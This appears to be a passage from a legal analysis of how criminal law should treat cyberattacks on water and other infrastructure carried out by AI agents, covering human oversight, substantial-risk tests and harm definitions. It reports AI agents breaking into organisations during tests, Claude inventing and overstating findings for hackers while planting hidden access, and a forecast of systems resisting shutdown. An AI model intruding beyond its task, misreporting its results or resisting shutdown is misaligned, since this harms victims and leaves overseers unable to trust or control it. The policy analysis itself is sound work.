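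The percentage of the work done by an AI agent doesn't measure human oversight. If an agent sends 1,000 commands and a person approves only the one that stops the pump, the agent has done 99.9% of the work, but the person still made the decision that cut off the water.

The hackers made several such decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the final selection of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing two to six hours of work on a database. Claude waited for approval at those points, so the reviewer could have taken longer.

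The hackers' information was less reliable. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming credentials that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. At a waterworks, a person who trusted such a report might approve access to a pump's controller, thinking it was a billing computer. Anthropic does not report whether the hackers ever refused a request, so it is unknown whether they exercised judgement.

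Taken as a whole, the campaign probably had meaningful human oversight. A law confined to unsupervised attacks would then exclude one of the best-documented cases of an AI agent doing most of the work in a cyberattack. (It would fail other elements too, as it was espionage and Anthropic reports no disruption.)

Whether an attack had human oversight may depend on whether the test applies to the whole campaign or to a single step. In the database example, Claude had already created a hidden account for later access when the human review took place, and the review covered only which data to take. An infrastructure standard ought to cover planting access in this way. If the victim had been a grid operator, a prosecutor could have argued that nobody supervised the most important step. The defence would reply that approving the use of stolen credentials implied approval of what followed. If a statute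 does not specify whether oversight applies to the campaign or the step, a court will have to choose.

### One action every ten seconds

According to Cohen and colleagues, OpenAI's agents took roughly 17,000 actions at Hugging Face in under two days. To review them all as they happened, a person would have had to check about one every ten seconds, day and night.

If each action took a minute to review, one reviewer would need 283 hours, or nearly twelve days without sleep. Keeping up would take six reviewers at a time, or 18 people a day in eight-hour shifts. Those figures assume an average rate, but at its peak GTG-1002's use of Claude reached several operations per second.

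A rule requiring approval of every action would therefore be too strict. It would classify almost any fast agent as unsupervised, even though most actions, such as listing the files in a folder, hardly matter. If the agent paused for only one action in a hundred, a person would face 170 decisions, about one every 17 minutes, and could think about each. But software would have to pick out the important actions, and an agent that misidentified the pump's controller as an office printer would not pause. It is safer to fix the stopping points in advance, for example by requiring approval before the agent accesses any machine with a different owner or sends any command that changes a control setting.

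Some approvers will click "yes" to everything, however few the requests. Roff and Moyes's second premise concerns this kind of person. The timing of the clicks reveals obvious cases, since nobody can read 170 technical requests in three minutes. But someone who waits a quarter of an hour and approves without reading would leave a record much like a careful supervisor's. A few refusals would be good evidence of judgement, but their absence is weaker evidence that judgement is lacking, because a saboteur whose agent does only what he wants has nothing to refuse.

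### Leaving the agent and losing control of it

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to cut off the water to a particular hill, then boards a ten-hour flight with no internet connection. He chose and understood the target and the effect, but he can no longer stop the attack. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) similarly describes autonomous weapons as ones that a person activates and that then select and attack a target without further approval. That person may not know exactly what the weapon will strike. The man on the plane knows what the agent will attack if he named the hill, but not if he told it to attack any water system in the state.

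Detailed instructions might partly substitute for his presence. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores "advance control directives", which people would write before deploying an autonomous system, as a basis for responsibility when the system acts too fast for a person to control in the moment. This seems reasonable for a security tester who instructs the agent to stay on certain machines and enforces those instructions with technical limits. But instructions are a poor reason to treat the attack on the hill as supervised, because nobody could call it off if the outage began to endanger a hospital. The man's guilt hardly depends on whether the attack counts as supervised, because he meant to do it and ordinary hacking law therefore already covers him.

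In the opposite case, a supervisor watches closely, sees the agent reach the controller and presses stop, but the agent carries on. Just Security warns that a particularly capable future system might resist attempts to shut it down, though this is a forecast, not a recorded case. A broken connection could have the same result today. Even a working stop command may come too late for the homes on the hill, because a pump the agent has switched off stays off until somebody restarts it.

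This supervisor had information and used his judgement, but he had no power to intervene when it mattered, so his oversight was not meaningful on the four questions. The special law would therefore apply to him, even though he was conscientious and his equipment failed, while it might not apply to the patient clicker. In a criminal case, the court would have to use the fault element to protect him, perhaps by considering whether he had tested the stop command beforehand. A safety duty on developers needs no such protection because it does not depend on blame. The company should check whether the stop command might fail before anybody uses the agent.

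### Whose oversight counts?

The statutes refer to "human" oversight without specifying which human. The human could be the attacker, the deployer (the person or company that runs the agent) or the developer that trained the model.

A developer's power to close an account is a poor test of whether an attack was supervised. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the hackers approved the main steps, but people at Anthropic also had some control and banned the hackers' accounts over the ten days after detecting the campaign. If that power counted as oversight, hardly any attack that used a commercial model would be unsupervised. Just Security notes that the campaign's discovery depended on the hackers' use of a proprietary model, whose owner could see what they were doing and cut them off. With a downloaded model, no owner could have done this, but the victims would have suffered the same break-in.

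In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was both developer and deployer and could stop the test, but this was of little use while it did not know about the break-in. Cohen and colleagues report that the break-in happened on 11 July, Hugging Face announced it on the 16th, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible only days after that. Anthropic had a record of what its agents did, but this was not supervision because nobody read it until later. It learned that its models had broken into three organisations when it went back through the transcripts of its own tests, and two of the three had not noticed.

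Some observers called the Hugging Face break-in "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to run the test with reduced safeguards. That decision matters to whether OpenAI was at fault, but it does not mean that anyone was supervising the agents when they left the test. The philosophers' tracing condition obscures the difference between fault and supervision, because a responsible designer can satisfy it without being present.

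Read literally, "human intervention" could include a utility worker who drives to the booster station and restarts the pump. A statute can avoid this by counting only oversight by people who could give the agent instructions during the run. For a criminal offence, those people would be the attacker or the deployer. A developer's monitoring of its customers should be covered separately, under the developer's own duties.

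### The case for the condition

The argument for treating unsupervised attacks separately has four premises:

1. Legislators wrote hacking law for people who mean to break in.
2. AI agents can break in where nobody meant them to.
3. An unsupervised agent lacks restraints that a person would bring.
4. A law confined to unsupervised attacks deals with this danger and leaves ordinary hacking law alone.

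The first premise is largely right. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Even the American provision on reckless damage requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The legal gap may still be smaller than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could plausibly accuse a company of recklessness if it disabled safeguards and left a capable model connected to outside networks.

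The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models support the second premise, although none of the known victims was a utility.

The third premise combines two restraints, the limited supply of skilled people and a person's ability to pause or abort an attack. On the first, Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became markedly less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion, as the hackers exhausted their initial technical resources. Agents would ease the shortage of skilled people whether or not a person supervises them, as GTG-1002 demonstrated. Only the ability to pause or abort an attack depends on oversight, so it is the better reason for the condition.

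The fourth premise is the weakest. The oversight condition identifies the cases that hacking law handles badly, but it does not create the offence that hacking law lacks, which is one that can be committed recklessly. A prosecutor needs that offence to convict the sleeping contractor. Once it exists, it works equally well against a contractor who was awake, and the oversight condition only gives the defence something to dispute.

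### The case against it

The simplest objection to this condition is that victims suffer the same harm whether or not a human supervises the attack. This alone proves little, because criminal law also judges what the offender did and intended, which is why it distinguishes murder from manslaughter. Supporters of the condition must still explain why the absence of a supervisor makes an attack more dangerous or its author more blameworthy. They can fairly answer that there is no chance to call off an unsupervised attack, but this doesn't explain why a saboteur who carefully approves every step should escape the special offence.

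Another objection is that an attacker could get around the condition by paying somebody to sit at a console and press "approve". The question about judgement is meant to identify such cases, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the supervisor was not really thinking, and the attacker can coach him to seem as if he was.

The most damaging objection to this condition in a criminal case is that it is hard to prove. A prosecutor has to prove that no one was overseeing the attack, even though the people behind it may never be identified, as in the five Swiss attacks. Anthropic inferred from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude had done most of the work by itself. Such evidence can establish that no person typed the commands, but it can't rule out that someone was watching them.

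The same difficulty hardly matters for a developer's safety duty, because a company can assume that nobody will be supervising and test how the agent behaves. The condition is therefore tolerable in a scenario that developers must prepare for, but it is a poor choice as an element of a crime.

### Three possible repairs

A legislature could presume that oversight was absent unless the operator produced records of it. This would suit companies, since Cohen and colleagues already advise them to record each decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and the containment relied on. A regulator could ask for similar records of approvals during a run, with times, and disregard approvals given too quickly for anyone to have reviewed them, such as 400 in a minute.

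The presumption from missing logs would work badly against criminals, who can delete or invent their logs. Agents' own records are also unreliable, as Claude's false claims showed. American courts generally do not let a criminal statute make the defendant disprove an element of the offence, so the presumption fits a civil penalty better than a prison sentence.

Replacing "meaningful" with "effective" would achieve little. Article 36 considered "effective", "appropriate" and "sufficient", and concluded that each leaves the same question open. "Effective" could also lead courts to judge oversight in hindsight. If the pump stopped, a court might infer that the oversight had failed, even though a saboteur who wanted the pump to stop would consider it effective. Writing the four questions into the statute would give courts more guidance than a different adjective would.

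The most promising fix is to apply the offence whether or not anyone was supervising, and to treat the absence of oversight as an aggravating factor that increases the sentence. A saboteur who approves every command would still be guilty of the basic offence, and having a token supervisor could at most reduce an attacker's sentence. The increase should depend on a fairly narrow fact, such as launching an agent with no working means of stopping it. That is easier to prove than the absence of "meaningful" supervision, and it reflects the restraint that the attacker gave up.

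Proof would still be a problem in some cases. American prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, almost any fact that raises the maximum sentence. They would avoid that burden only if the aggravating factor guided the judge's choice of sentence within the existing range. The factor also would not help in the case of the sleeping contractor unless the basic offence covers recklessness.

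## What makes a risk substantial

An offence that applies whether or not anyone was supervising still needs a threshold. If the threshold is the loss of water, the guilt of the contractor at the booster station depends on luck. A legislature can set the threshold earlier, at the point where conduct creates danger. Most countries already do this with drunk drivers, who commit an offence even if they get home safely.

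The law of attempts covers some of these cases, such as a saboteur whose command fails to stop the pump. But an attempt normally requires that the person wanted the result, and the contractor didn't want anyone to lose water. An offence of creating a risk could apply to him. It would also let the authorities step in before a death or another harm that no fine can undo.

The objection is that he would be punished for harm that did not happen, because somebody estimated afterwards that it might have. Legislatures partly accept this objection, since they usually punish risk much less severely than harm. In Colorado, for example, recklessly causing a death is a felony that carries two to six years in prison, while recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious injury is a misdemeanour.

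### No fixed percentage

American lawyers usually start from the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. The code doesn't set a minimum percentage chance of harm for a risk to count as substantial.

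In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court explained how a court can decide whether a risk is substantial without a numerical threshold. In 1997, Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, skied straight down a bumpy slope at Vail, out of control, and killed another skier. A county court dismissed the manslaughter charge because it did not think his skiing was dangerous enough. A district court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that a risk was substantial only if death was more likely than not. Skiing too fast rarely kills anyone. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions on the mountain.

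The state's supreme court reversed the district court's decision. It held that a court must consider both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If someone points a revolver with a single bullet at another person's head and pulls the trigger, the risk of death is substantial even though the chance of death is at most one in six. A high chance of very minor harm probably isn't a substantial risk. The risk must also be unjustifiable, which depends on why the person took it. A surgeon can justifiably perform an operation with a 75% chance of killing a patient who would certainly die without it.

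If a risk is judged by the severity of the harm as well as its probability, a 2% chance of poisoning a town's water could be substantial, while a 90% chance of disabling the utility's office printer would not be.

The Colorado Supreme Court also warned against describing conduct too generally. Driving a truck is not especially dangerous, but driving one on a highway with failing brakes is. "Running an AI agent overnight" is also too general. A court would need to know which machines the agent could reach, what the contractor had told it to do and whether it had gone beyond its instructions before.

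The ruling only sent Hall to trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing* reports that he was convicted of criminally negligent homicide and given 90 days in jail. That offence also requires a substantial risk, but the defendant need not have been aware of it.

### Two clauses the Supreme Court struck down

The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give ordinary people fair notice of what they prohibit, and a badly written risk test can fail that requirement. The Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned felons caught with guns. They normally faced up to 10 years in prison, but three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" raised the range to between 15 years and life. The definition listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, then added any felony that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential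 risk of physical injury".

Samuel Johnson's disputed earlier crime was possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Under the court's precedents, a judge could not consider what Johnson had done with the gun, and instead had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how dangerous that was. But nobody knew how to identify the ordinary case. For attempted burglary, some justices had pictured a violent chase, and others a householder shouting from a window while the burglar ran away. It was also unclear how much risk was enough, since the four listed crimes differ so much in how dangerous they are. The court thought either uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but together they made the clause unconstitutional.

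The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions, Attorney General v. Dimaya* (2018) struck down a similar clause, which defined a "crime of violence" as a felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of physical force. The government had tried to deport James Dimaya, a lawful resident since 1992, over two burglaries. Again a judge had to imagine a typical burglary. Only about 7% of burglaries involve violence, according to a figure the court cited. The government argued that this clause was clearer because it covered only force used in the course of the crime. The court thought this made no difference, since the danger of a crime ordinarily arises while somebody is committing it.

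Both decisions left ordinary risk tests in place. Dozens of federal and state laws use phrases such as "substantial risk", and the court did not doubt that these laws are generally constitutional when applied to what a defendant did on a particular occasion.

### Writing a clause that would survive

An infrastructure offence should therefore require that the specific acts in the case created a substantial risk. For example, it could require that the commands the agent sent created a substantial risk of cutting off water to 1,000 homes. The jury can then examine the logs, the controller and the pump. If the law instead banned any autonomous cyberattack "of a kind that endangers the public", a judge might have to imagine a typical attack by an AI agent, and there is hardly any record to base one on.

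A drafter should also choose examples carefully. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the *Johnson* opinion, had earlier pointed out that the phrase "shades of red" is clear on its own but becomes confusing at the end of a list that includes navy blue. A clause that covered "disabling a safety system, stealing a password or otherwise creating a serious risk" would have the same defect, because stealing a password may not create a serious risk.

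Even under a test based on real conduct, if the utility disconnects the agent, the court has to estimate what the agent would have done next. There is no way to check such an estimate for a human intruder, but investigators could run the same model with the same instructions in a copy of the network several hundred times and count how often it stops the pump. This would be better evidence than the justices had about burglars, though its reliability would depend on how closely the copy matched the real network, and the developer might have withdrawn that version of the model.

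The Constitution allows more vagueness in a civil law than in a criminal one, because the penalties are usually less severe. In Dimaya's case, four of the five justices in the majority applied the stricter criminal standard because deportation is so grave. The fifth, Neil Gorsuch, doubted that civil laws in general should get the looser standard. This matters for California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to assess a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe. The company has to imagine many possible attacks, which resembles the problem of imagining a crime's ordinary case. SB 53 is probably still less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because the company does the imagining itself, in a framework that it publishes, and is penalized for failing to publish, report or follow the framework.

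### Does the adjective matter?

"Foreseeable" describes whether somebody could have anticipated the harm, while the other common words describe the size of the risk. Once engineers have explained how a network scan can freeze an old controller, a freeze is foreseeable even if it happens only once in a million scans. "Material" usually means large enough to affect a decision. SB 53 pairs the two words, which seems to exclude both a catastrophe nobody could have anticipated and one so unlikely that no sensible company would change its plans because of it.

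"Significant" and "substantial" are much harder to separate. In Johnson's case, Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but not the reasoning, and treated a "serious" risk as one that is "significant" or "important". When Chief Justice John Roberts tried to distinguish "serious potential risk" from "substantial risk" in Dimaya's case, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that this was "slicing the baloney mighty thin". A legislature would probably change very little by swapping one of these adjectives for another, and would achieve more by naming the harm and the period in which it might occur.

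The law could also specify whether the test concerns the level of risk or the increase in it. American mine-safety law classifies some violations as "significant and substantial". According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, one step in the test is how far the violation increases the likelihood of a particular hazard. The choice is difficult for attacks on safety systems, which can make a danger many times more likely but still unlikely.

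### Triton

In 2017 human hackers, working without an AI agent, broke into a refinery and installed malware, now known as Triton, on its safety system. SecurityWeek identifies the victim as the Saudi company Petro Rabigh. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed the malware to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. The department reports no injury.

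The potential harm was grave. A Justice Department official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) said the disabled function would normally stop a refinery from "catastrophic failure". The US Treasury, quoted by RFE/RL, cited researchers who had found that Triton could cause significant physical damage and loss of life. Robert Lee of Dragos called it the first malware specifically designed to kill people. The indictment, as the Justice Department summarises it, more cautiously alleges that the hackers gave themselves the ability to cause damage and injury. That is also consistent with wanting to wreck the plant or keep a threat in reserve, rather than to kill.

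A rule that required injury would not cover this attack. Prosecutors charged Gladkikh with conspiracy and attempt to damage an energy facility, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Those charges fit because he allegedly intended the damage. If an AI agent disabled a safety system while pursuing some other goal, there might be nobody to charge with an attempt, and an offence of creating a risk would be the natural replacement.

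Whether a risk is substantial can depend on whether it is measured by how much the probability increased or by how high it became. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressure in a refinery becomes dangerous once every ten years on average, and that the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand. In any given month, the chance of a dangerous build-up that the system fails to stop is about 0.0008%. If hackers use malware to disable the system for that month, the chance rises to about 0.8%, which is a thousand times higher but still less than 1%. A court could call that risk substantial because several people might die. If the hackers can also cause the build-up through the ordinary controls, 0.8% is far too low an estimate, because the danger then depends mainly on what they decide to do.

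A legislature could spare juries this calculation by making it an offence in itself to disable a safety system that protects people's lives. This seems sensible, since such a system exists only because its designers thought the danger was worth guarding against.

### When to judge the risk, and on whose knowledge

A court that knew every fact would have no probability to estimate. The revolver either has the bullet under the hammer or does not, and Triton may have been bound to trigger the shutdown because of a flaw its makers had missed. A statute therefore has to specify whose knowledge the probability should be based on.

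The estimate of risk should be the one a competent observer would make from the facts available at the time, plus anything else the defendant knew. The contractor knew that his agent had strayed in two earlier runs, so the estimate should include that. Full hindsight would make Triton look harmless and every agent that did damage look dangerous. Using only the defendant's own beliefs would reward a defendant who never checks what his agent can reach.

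A defendant's awareness of the risk is a separate question. In Hall's case, the court allowed a jury to infer awareness from the defendant's training, or from what a reasonable person with his knowledge would have understood. But the jury could not convict him of recklessness if he was unaware of the risk.

Information that only the agent had is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent, after the contractor launched it, read a network map showing that the next machine controlled a pump, and the contractor never saw the map. That makes the agent's next command more dangerous, but it doesn't make his decision to launch the agent any worse. His guilt should therefore not depend on the map, though a duty to report incidents could take it into account.

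The timing matters just as much. Again with invented numbers, suppose that when the contractor goes to bed there is:

- a 5% chance that the agent will leave the client's network;
- a 2% chance that it will then reach a utility's controller;
- a 50% chance that it will then cause a serious outage.

The risk is 0.05% at launch and 50% at 2 a.m., when the agent has reached the controller. The fair time to judge the sleeping contractor is at launch, because launching the agent is the last decision he makes. But someone watching the agent makes a new decision each time he lets it continue.

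Planted access raises a related problem, because the harm depends on a later act. Justice Thomas would have decided Johnson's case on the ground that possessing a shotgun is too remote from any injury, since someone must still choose to use it. A hidden account on a grid operator's network is similar if a person must decide to come back and use it. The comparison is weaker if an AI agent controls the account and has been instructed to open the breakers on a certain date, because the blackout no longer depends on a further human choice.

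### Do the victim's safeguards count?

If courts followed mine-safety law, a manual backup would not reduce the risk they attribute to an intruder. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission describes a judge who thought a missing roof support was unlikely to injure anyone because miners were not allowed to stand under the unsupported part, the mine used temporary supports and extra bolts, and the crew would soon have secured the roof. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected this kind of reasoning in a case involving a roof collapse. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Secretary of Labor v. Consolidation Coal Company* (2018), the judge in that case had wrongly relied on redundant safety measures and on miners being careful.

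The rule makes sense for a mine operator. Mines have several layers of protection because each layer sometimes fails. An operator who could excuse neglecting one layer by pointing to another might neglect all of them.

Under the same law, a defect in emergency equipment can be a serious violation even though the equipment does nothing on an ordinary day. In the case summarised in Justia's *Cumberland Coal Resources, LP v. MSHR, et al* (2013), the court let stand a finding that inadequate lifelines, which guide miners to an exit, were a significant and substantial violation. In *Knox Creek Coal Corporation v. Secretary of Labor*, the appeals judge Wynn (2016) considered badly sealed enclosures around electrical equipment, which may be harmless until gas meets a spark. If a court considered only how often mines catch fire, few such defects would seem important. A disabled safety system at a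 refinery is also dangerous because of what could happen in an emergency, even if emergencies are rare.

Criminal law should copy the rule on backups only in part. The mine operator owes its workers every layer of protection, and the classification is part of a regulatory scheme. If a criminal court ignored the manual controls that staff used to keep the water flowing at Aliquippa in 2023, it would punish an intruder for a greater danger than he created.

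It seems better to count the safeguards that were actually in place, according to how reliable they realistically were. If staff could reach the station in time on nine nights out of ten, stopping the pump creates a one-in-ten chance of dry taps, even if they arrived in time that night. A safeguard that the attacker disabled should not count in the attacker's favour. A developer assessing its model before release should not rely on a utility's safeguards at all, because it cannot know which utility an agent might reach or whether anyone there will be awake.

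### A thousand attempts

Suppose each attempt by an agent to interfere with a water system has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, a risk that might seem too small to punish. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts causes serious harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one serious harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
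| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% |

The result is very sensitive to the estimated chance of serious harm per attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, a 0.01% chance per attempt gives only a 9.5% chance of serious harm, while a 1% chance per attempt makes serious harm almost certain. An expert witness might struggle to say which estimate is right.

Attempts by copies of one agent are also unlikely to be independent. They may use the same method against the same model of controller, so they tend to succeed or fail together. At the extreme, either all 1,000 work or none do. The chance of any harm is then back to 0.1%, but if harm occurs, it affects all 1,000 sites. Correlation makes harm less likely but much more severe when it happens, while the expected number of harmful attempts stays at one.

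Real cases would probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the controllers share a hidden flaw, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of causing serious harm if they do and no chance if they don't. The average risk is still 0.1% per attempt, but the chance of at least one serious harm in 1,000 attempts is now about 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if the attempts were independent. If the flaw exists, the expected number of harmful attempts is ten. A prosecutor who presented the 63% figure without evidence of independence would be misleading the jury, though a 10% chance of about ten serious harms could easily be substantial.

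The odds that an attempt causes harm can also change during a campaign. They rise if the agent learns from its failures and fall if utilities warn each other and disconnect their controllers.

If a court judged each attempt separately, somebody could launch thousands of them without the court ever finding a substantial risk. *Hall* gives some support for judging the campaign as a whole. The court considered the skier's entire uncontrolled descent, not a single turn, and held that the risk could be to other people in general rather than to a particular victim. Similarly, a prosecutor should not have to identify which of 1,000 towns was going to lose its water.

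It is fair to add up the risk from a saboteur's repeated attempts, because he has no justification for them. Enough repetition makes almost anything dangerous, and a bus company that runs millions of journeys will probably kill somebody eventually. Nobody calls the company reckless, because its service is valuable and it takes reasonable care, so the risk is not "unjustifiable".

The decision is probably the best unit for measuring risk in a criminal offence. A man who tells an agent to try to break into every water system in a state has made one decision, and he should answer for the combined risk of all the attempts that follow. If the contractor schedules his test to run every night, a 0.05% risk per night comes to about 17% over a year, assuming the nights are independent. He has a legitimate reason to test his client's network, but not to leave out a simple block on outside connections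 that would remove most of the danger.

Prosecutors should not add together the attempts of strangers who happen to use the same tool. But a developer's assessment should cover all of those attempts together, because its single decision to release a model makes them possible. SB 53's limit to a "single incident" seems to allow this. Under that limit, a developer does not have to add up the damage from separate incidents, but it can still add up the chances that one of them will be catastrophic.

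## Physical and environmental harm

A law against creating a substantial risk must still specify the harm being risked. Physical harm is the death, injury or illness of people, or damage to tangible things. Environmental harm is damage to water, air, soil or living things. Neither includes the loss of a service in itself. When the contractor's agent left 3,000 homes without water for nine hours, it may have caused no physical or environmental harm.

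### The borders of physical harm

Suppose the agent's commands had burnt out the pump's motor and burst a pipe. The motor, the pipe and the carpets in a flooded house would count as damaged property. If a resident slipped on the wet floor and broke her wrist, that would be an injury. If contaminated groundwater seeped into the pipes while the pressure was low and a child fell ill a week later, the illness would count too, though doctors might never connect it with the pump.

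A controller whose software the agent has erased is harder to classify. The hardware is intact, but the device no longer works. If a technician can reload the software from a backup in an hour, this hardly seems like physical damage. But if the utility has to buy a new controller and wait six weeks for delivery, it is in the same position as if the old one had been physically destroyed. A sensible rule would treat altered software as physical damage when the owner has to replace or physically repair the equipment.

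Equipment should not count as physically damaged just because it was replaced. A nervous utility might throw away a controller that a competent technician could have restored, and the attacker should not face a heavier charge because of that choice. The test should be whether restoration was reasonably possible. A legislature could instead count only visible damage, which is easier to prove. This would leave out little harm if the same law also covered the outage.

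Physical harm includes damage to objects other than the machine the attacker accessed. The food that spoiled in the French supermarkets was tangible, so ruining it was physical harm even where the fridges still worked.

Delayed treatment is the hardest case to classify. Postponing a routine scan by two days is an inconvenience, but a two-hour delay in treating a stroke may leave the patient unable to speak. A law can count a delay as harm only if the patient's condition worsens, which someone must then prove, or it can treat interference with medical care as a harm in itself.

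### The American and British lists

The US Congress chose to count interference with care. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as printed in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, punishes a first offence of damaging a computer with up to one year in prison if none of six listed harms is present. If one of them is, the maximum rises to five years for reckless damage and ten for intentional damage. The six harms are:

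- losses of at least $5,000 within a year;
- actual or potential interference with the medical care of at least one person;
- physical injury to any person;
- a threat to public health or safety;
- damage to a computer used by or for the US government in the administration of justice, national defence or national security;
- damage to ten or more protected computers within a year.

An offender who intentionally causes damage can be imprisoned for up to 20 years if they knowingly or recklessly cause serious bodily injury, and for life if they knowingly or recklessly cause death.

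In Britain, *Unauthorised acts causing, or creating risk of, serious damage* (2015), section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act, covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Damage to human welfare means death, illness or injury, or disruption to communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, or life if the act causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to national security or serious damage through death, illness or injury.

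| Harm | US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | UK section 3ZA |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Any physical injury to one person | Listed, but the damage must be serious |
| Medical care | Actual or potential interference with one person's care | Serious disruption of health services |
| Damaged equipment | Counts through its cost, from $5,000 | Not listed by itself |
| Pollution | Not listed | Listed, if serious |
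| Loss of water or power | Not listed by itself | Listed, if serious |
| Danger without harm | A threat to public health or safety is enough | A significant risk of serious damage is enough |

Each list has a gap. In Britain, wrecking a factory's machines does not necessarily count as any of the listed kinds of damage, so the prosecutor would have to connect the wreckage with something larger, such as the food supply or the national economy. The three compressors that an intruder destroyed at an Israeli food plant might not qualify under the British list.

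The American list leaves out pollution, but pollution near people is usually covered anyway because it costs somebody at least $5,000. The statute defines "loss" as any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the attack. The omission matters most when an attack kills the fish in a remote river and nobody pays to clean it up.

The lists also differ in the scale of harm they address. Under Congress's list, an injury to one person, even a sprained ankle, can raise the maximum sentence. Parliament focused on harm to whole communities and used the word "serious", without defining it, to exclude small cases. The British approach is closer to what legislators need for a law on infrastructure, but it leaves a jury to decide whether a flooded street or a sick family is serious enough.

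Under section 3ZA, doing an act includes causing an act to be done, and an "act" can be a series of acts, so a person who gives an AI agent an objective can commit the offence without typing any of the commands. However, the person must know that the act is unauthorised, and the sleeping contractor did not know this.

### Maroochy

The most useful test of both lists is a case from 2000 that did not involve AI. Vitek Boden had worked for a contractor, supervising the installation of radio-controlled sewage equipment for the council of Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people in Queensland, Australia. He resigned, and the council refused him a job. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that he then drove around the district on at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April, sending radio commands to the pumping stations. Pumps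 failed to run when they should have, and alarms did not reach the central computer.

About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped, equal to 2.3% of the 35 million litres that the district treated on an average day. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) attributes this volume to a single overflow on 26 March, which polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and then ran into a tidal canal. Abrams and Weiss attribute it to the attacks as a whole, and say that it reached parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. They quote an environmental official who said that marine life died, the creek turned black and residents found the stench unbearable.

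This time, by the laboratory's account, manual operation was not enough to prevent the overflow. Staff went out to run the pumps by hand because the central computer had lost proper control. The faults did not return to their normal level until October, six months after Boden's arrest. A court that counts manual backup when estimating risk should remember that one crew can look after one booster station far more easily than 142 pumping stations.

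The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and the contractor spent more than A$500,000. By the laboratory's conversion, the two sums total about US$395,000, which is less than 0.05% of the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53.

Both lists would cover an attack like this. In Britain the sewage would count as damage to the environment if a jury thought it serious. In the United States a prosecutor could rely on the cost and on the threat to public health from raw sewage in a residential area.

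The jury convicted Boden without relying on any law about infrastructure. According to the database Queensland Judgments, it found him guilty of 27 computer offences, two thefts and one count of wilfully and unlawfully causing serious environmental harm, and he received two years in prison. The court record shows that on 10 May 2002 the appeal judges set aside six of the convictions but did not change the sentence. Abrams and Weiss write instead that his appeal failed in March 2002.

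This is decent evidence that ordinary pollution law can deal with a deliberate attacker, but much weaker evidence that it can deal with AI agents. If a man's agent got into a sewage works' systems without his intending it, nobody could say that he had "wilfully" polluted a canal.

### Stuxnet and Muleshoe

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the standard example of software that breaks machines. It made gas centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Nobody reported an injury or a release of radioactive material.

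Destroying the centrifuges was extensive physical harm on any ordinary definition, but the British list does not include damage to equipment in its own right. Section 3ZA would cover the destruction only as damage to Iran's economy or national security, which is possible because the section applies to "any country". Under the American list, the cost of the machines would count, though the same statute exempts lawfully authorised activity by US intelligence agencies. The case suggests that a standard should list serious damage to equipment as a harm in itself. Otherwise a court might have to decide whether an enrichment plant contributes to a country's security before it could treat damage to the plant as harm.

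An attack in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas, did very little harm. In January 2024 attackers got into a control screen and a water tank overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes. Nathan Hammer reports these details in a newsletter, citing the US Treasury, and says the group called itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn.

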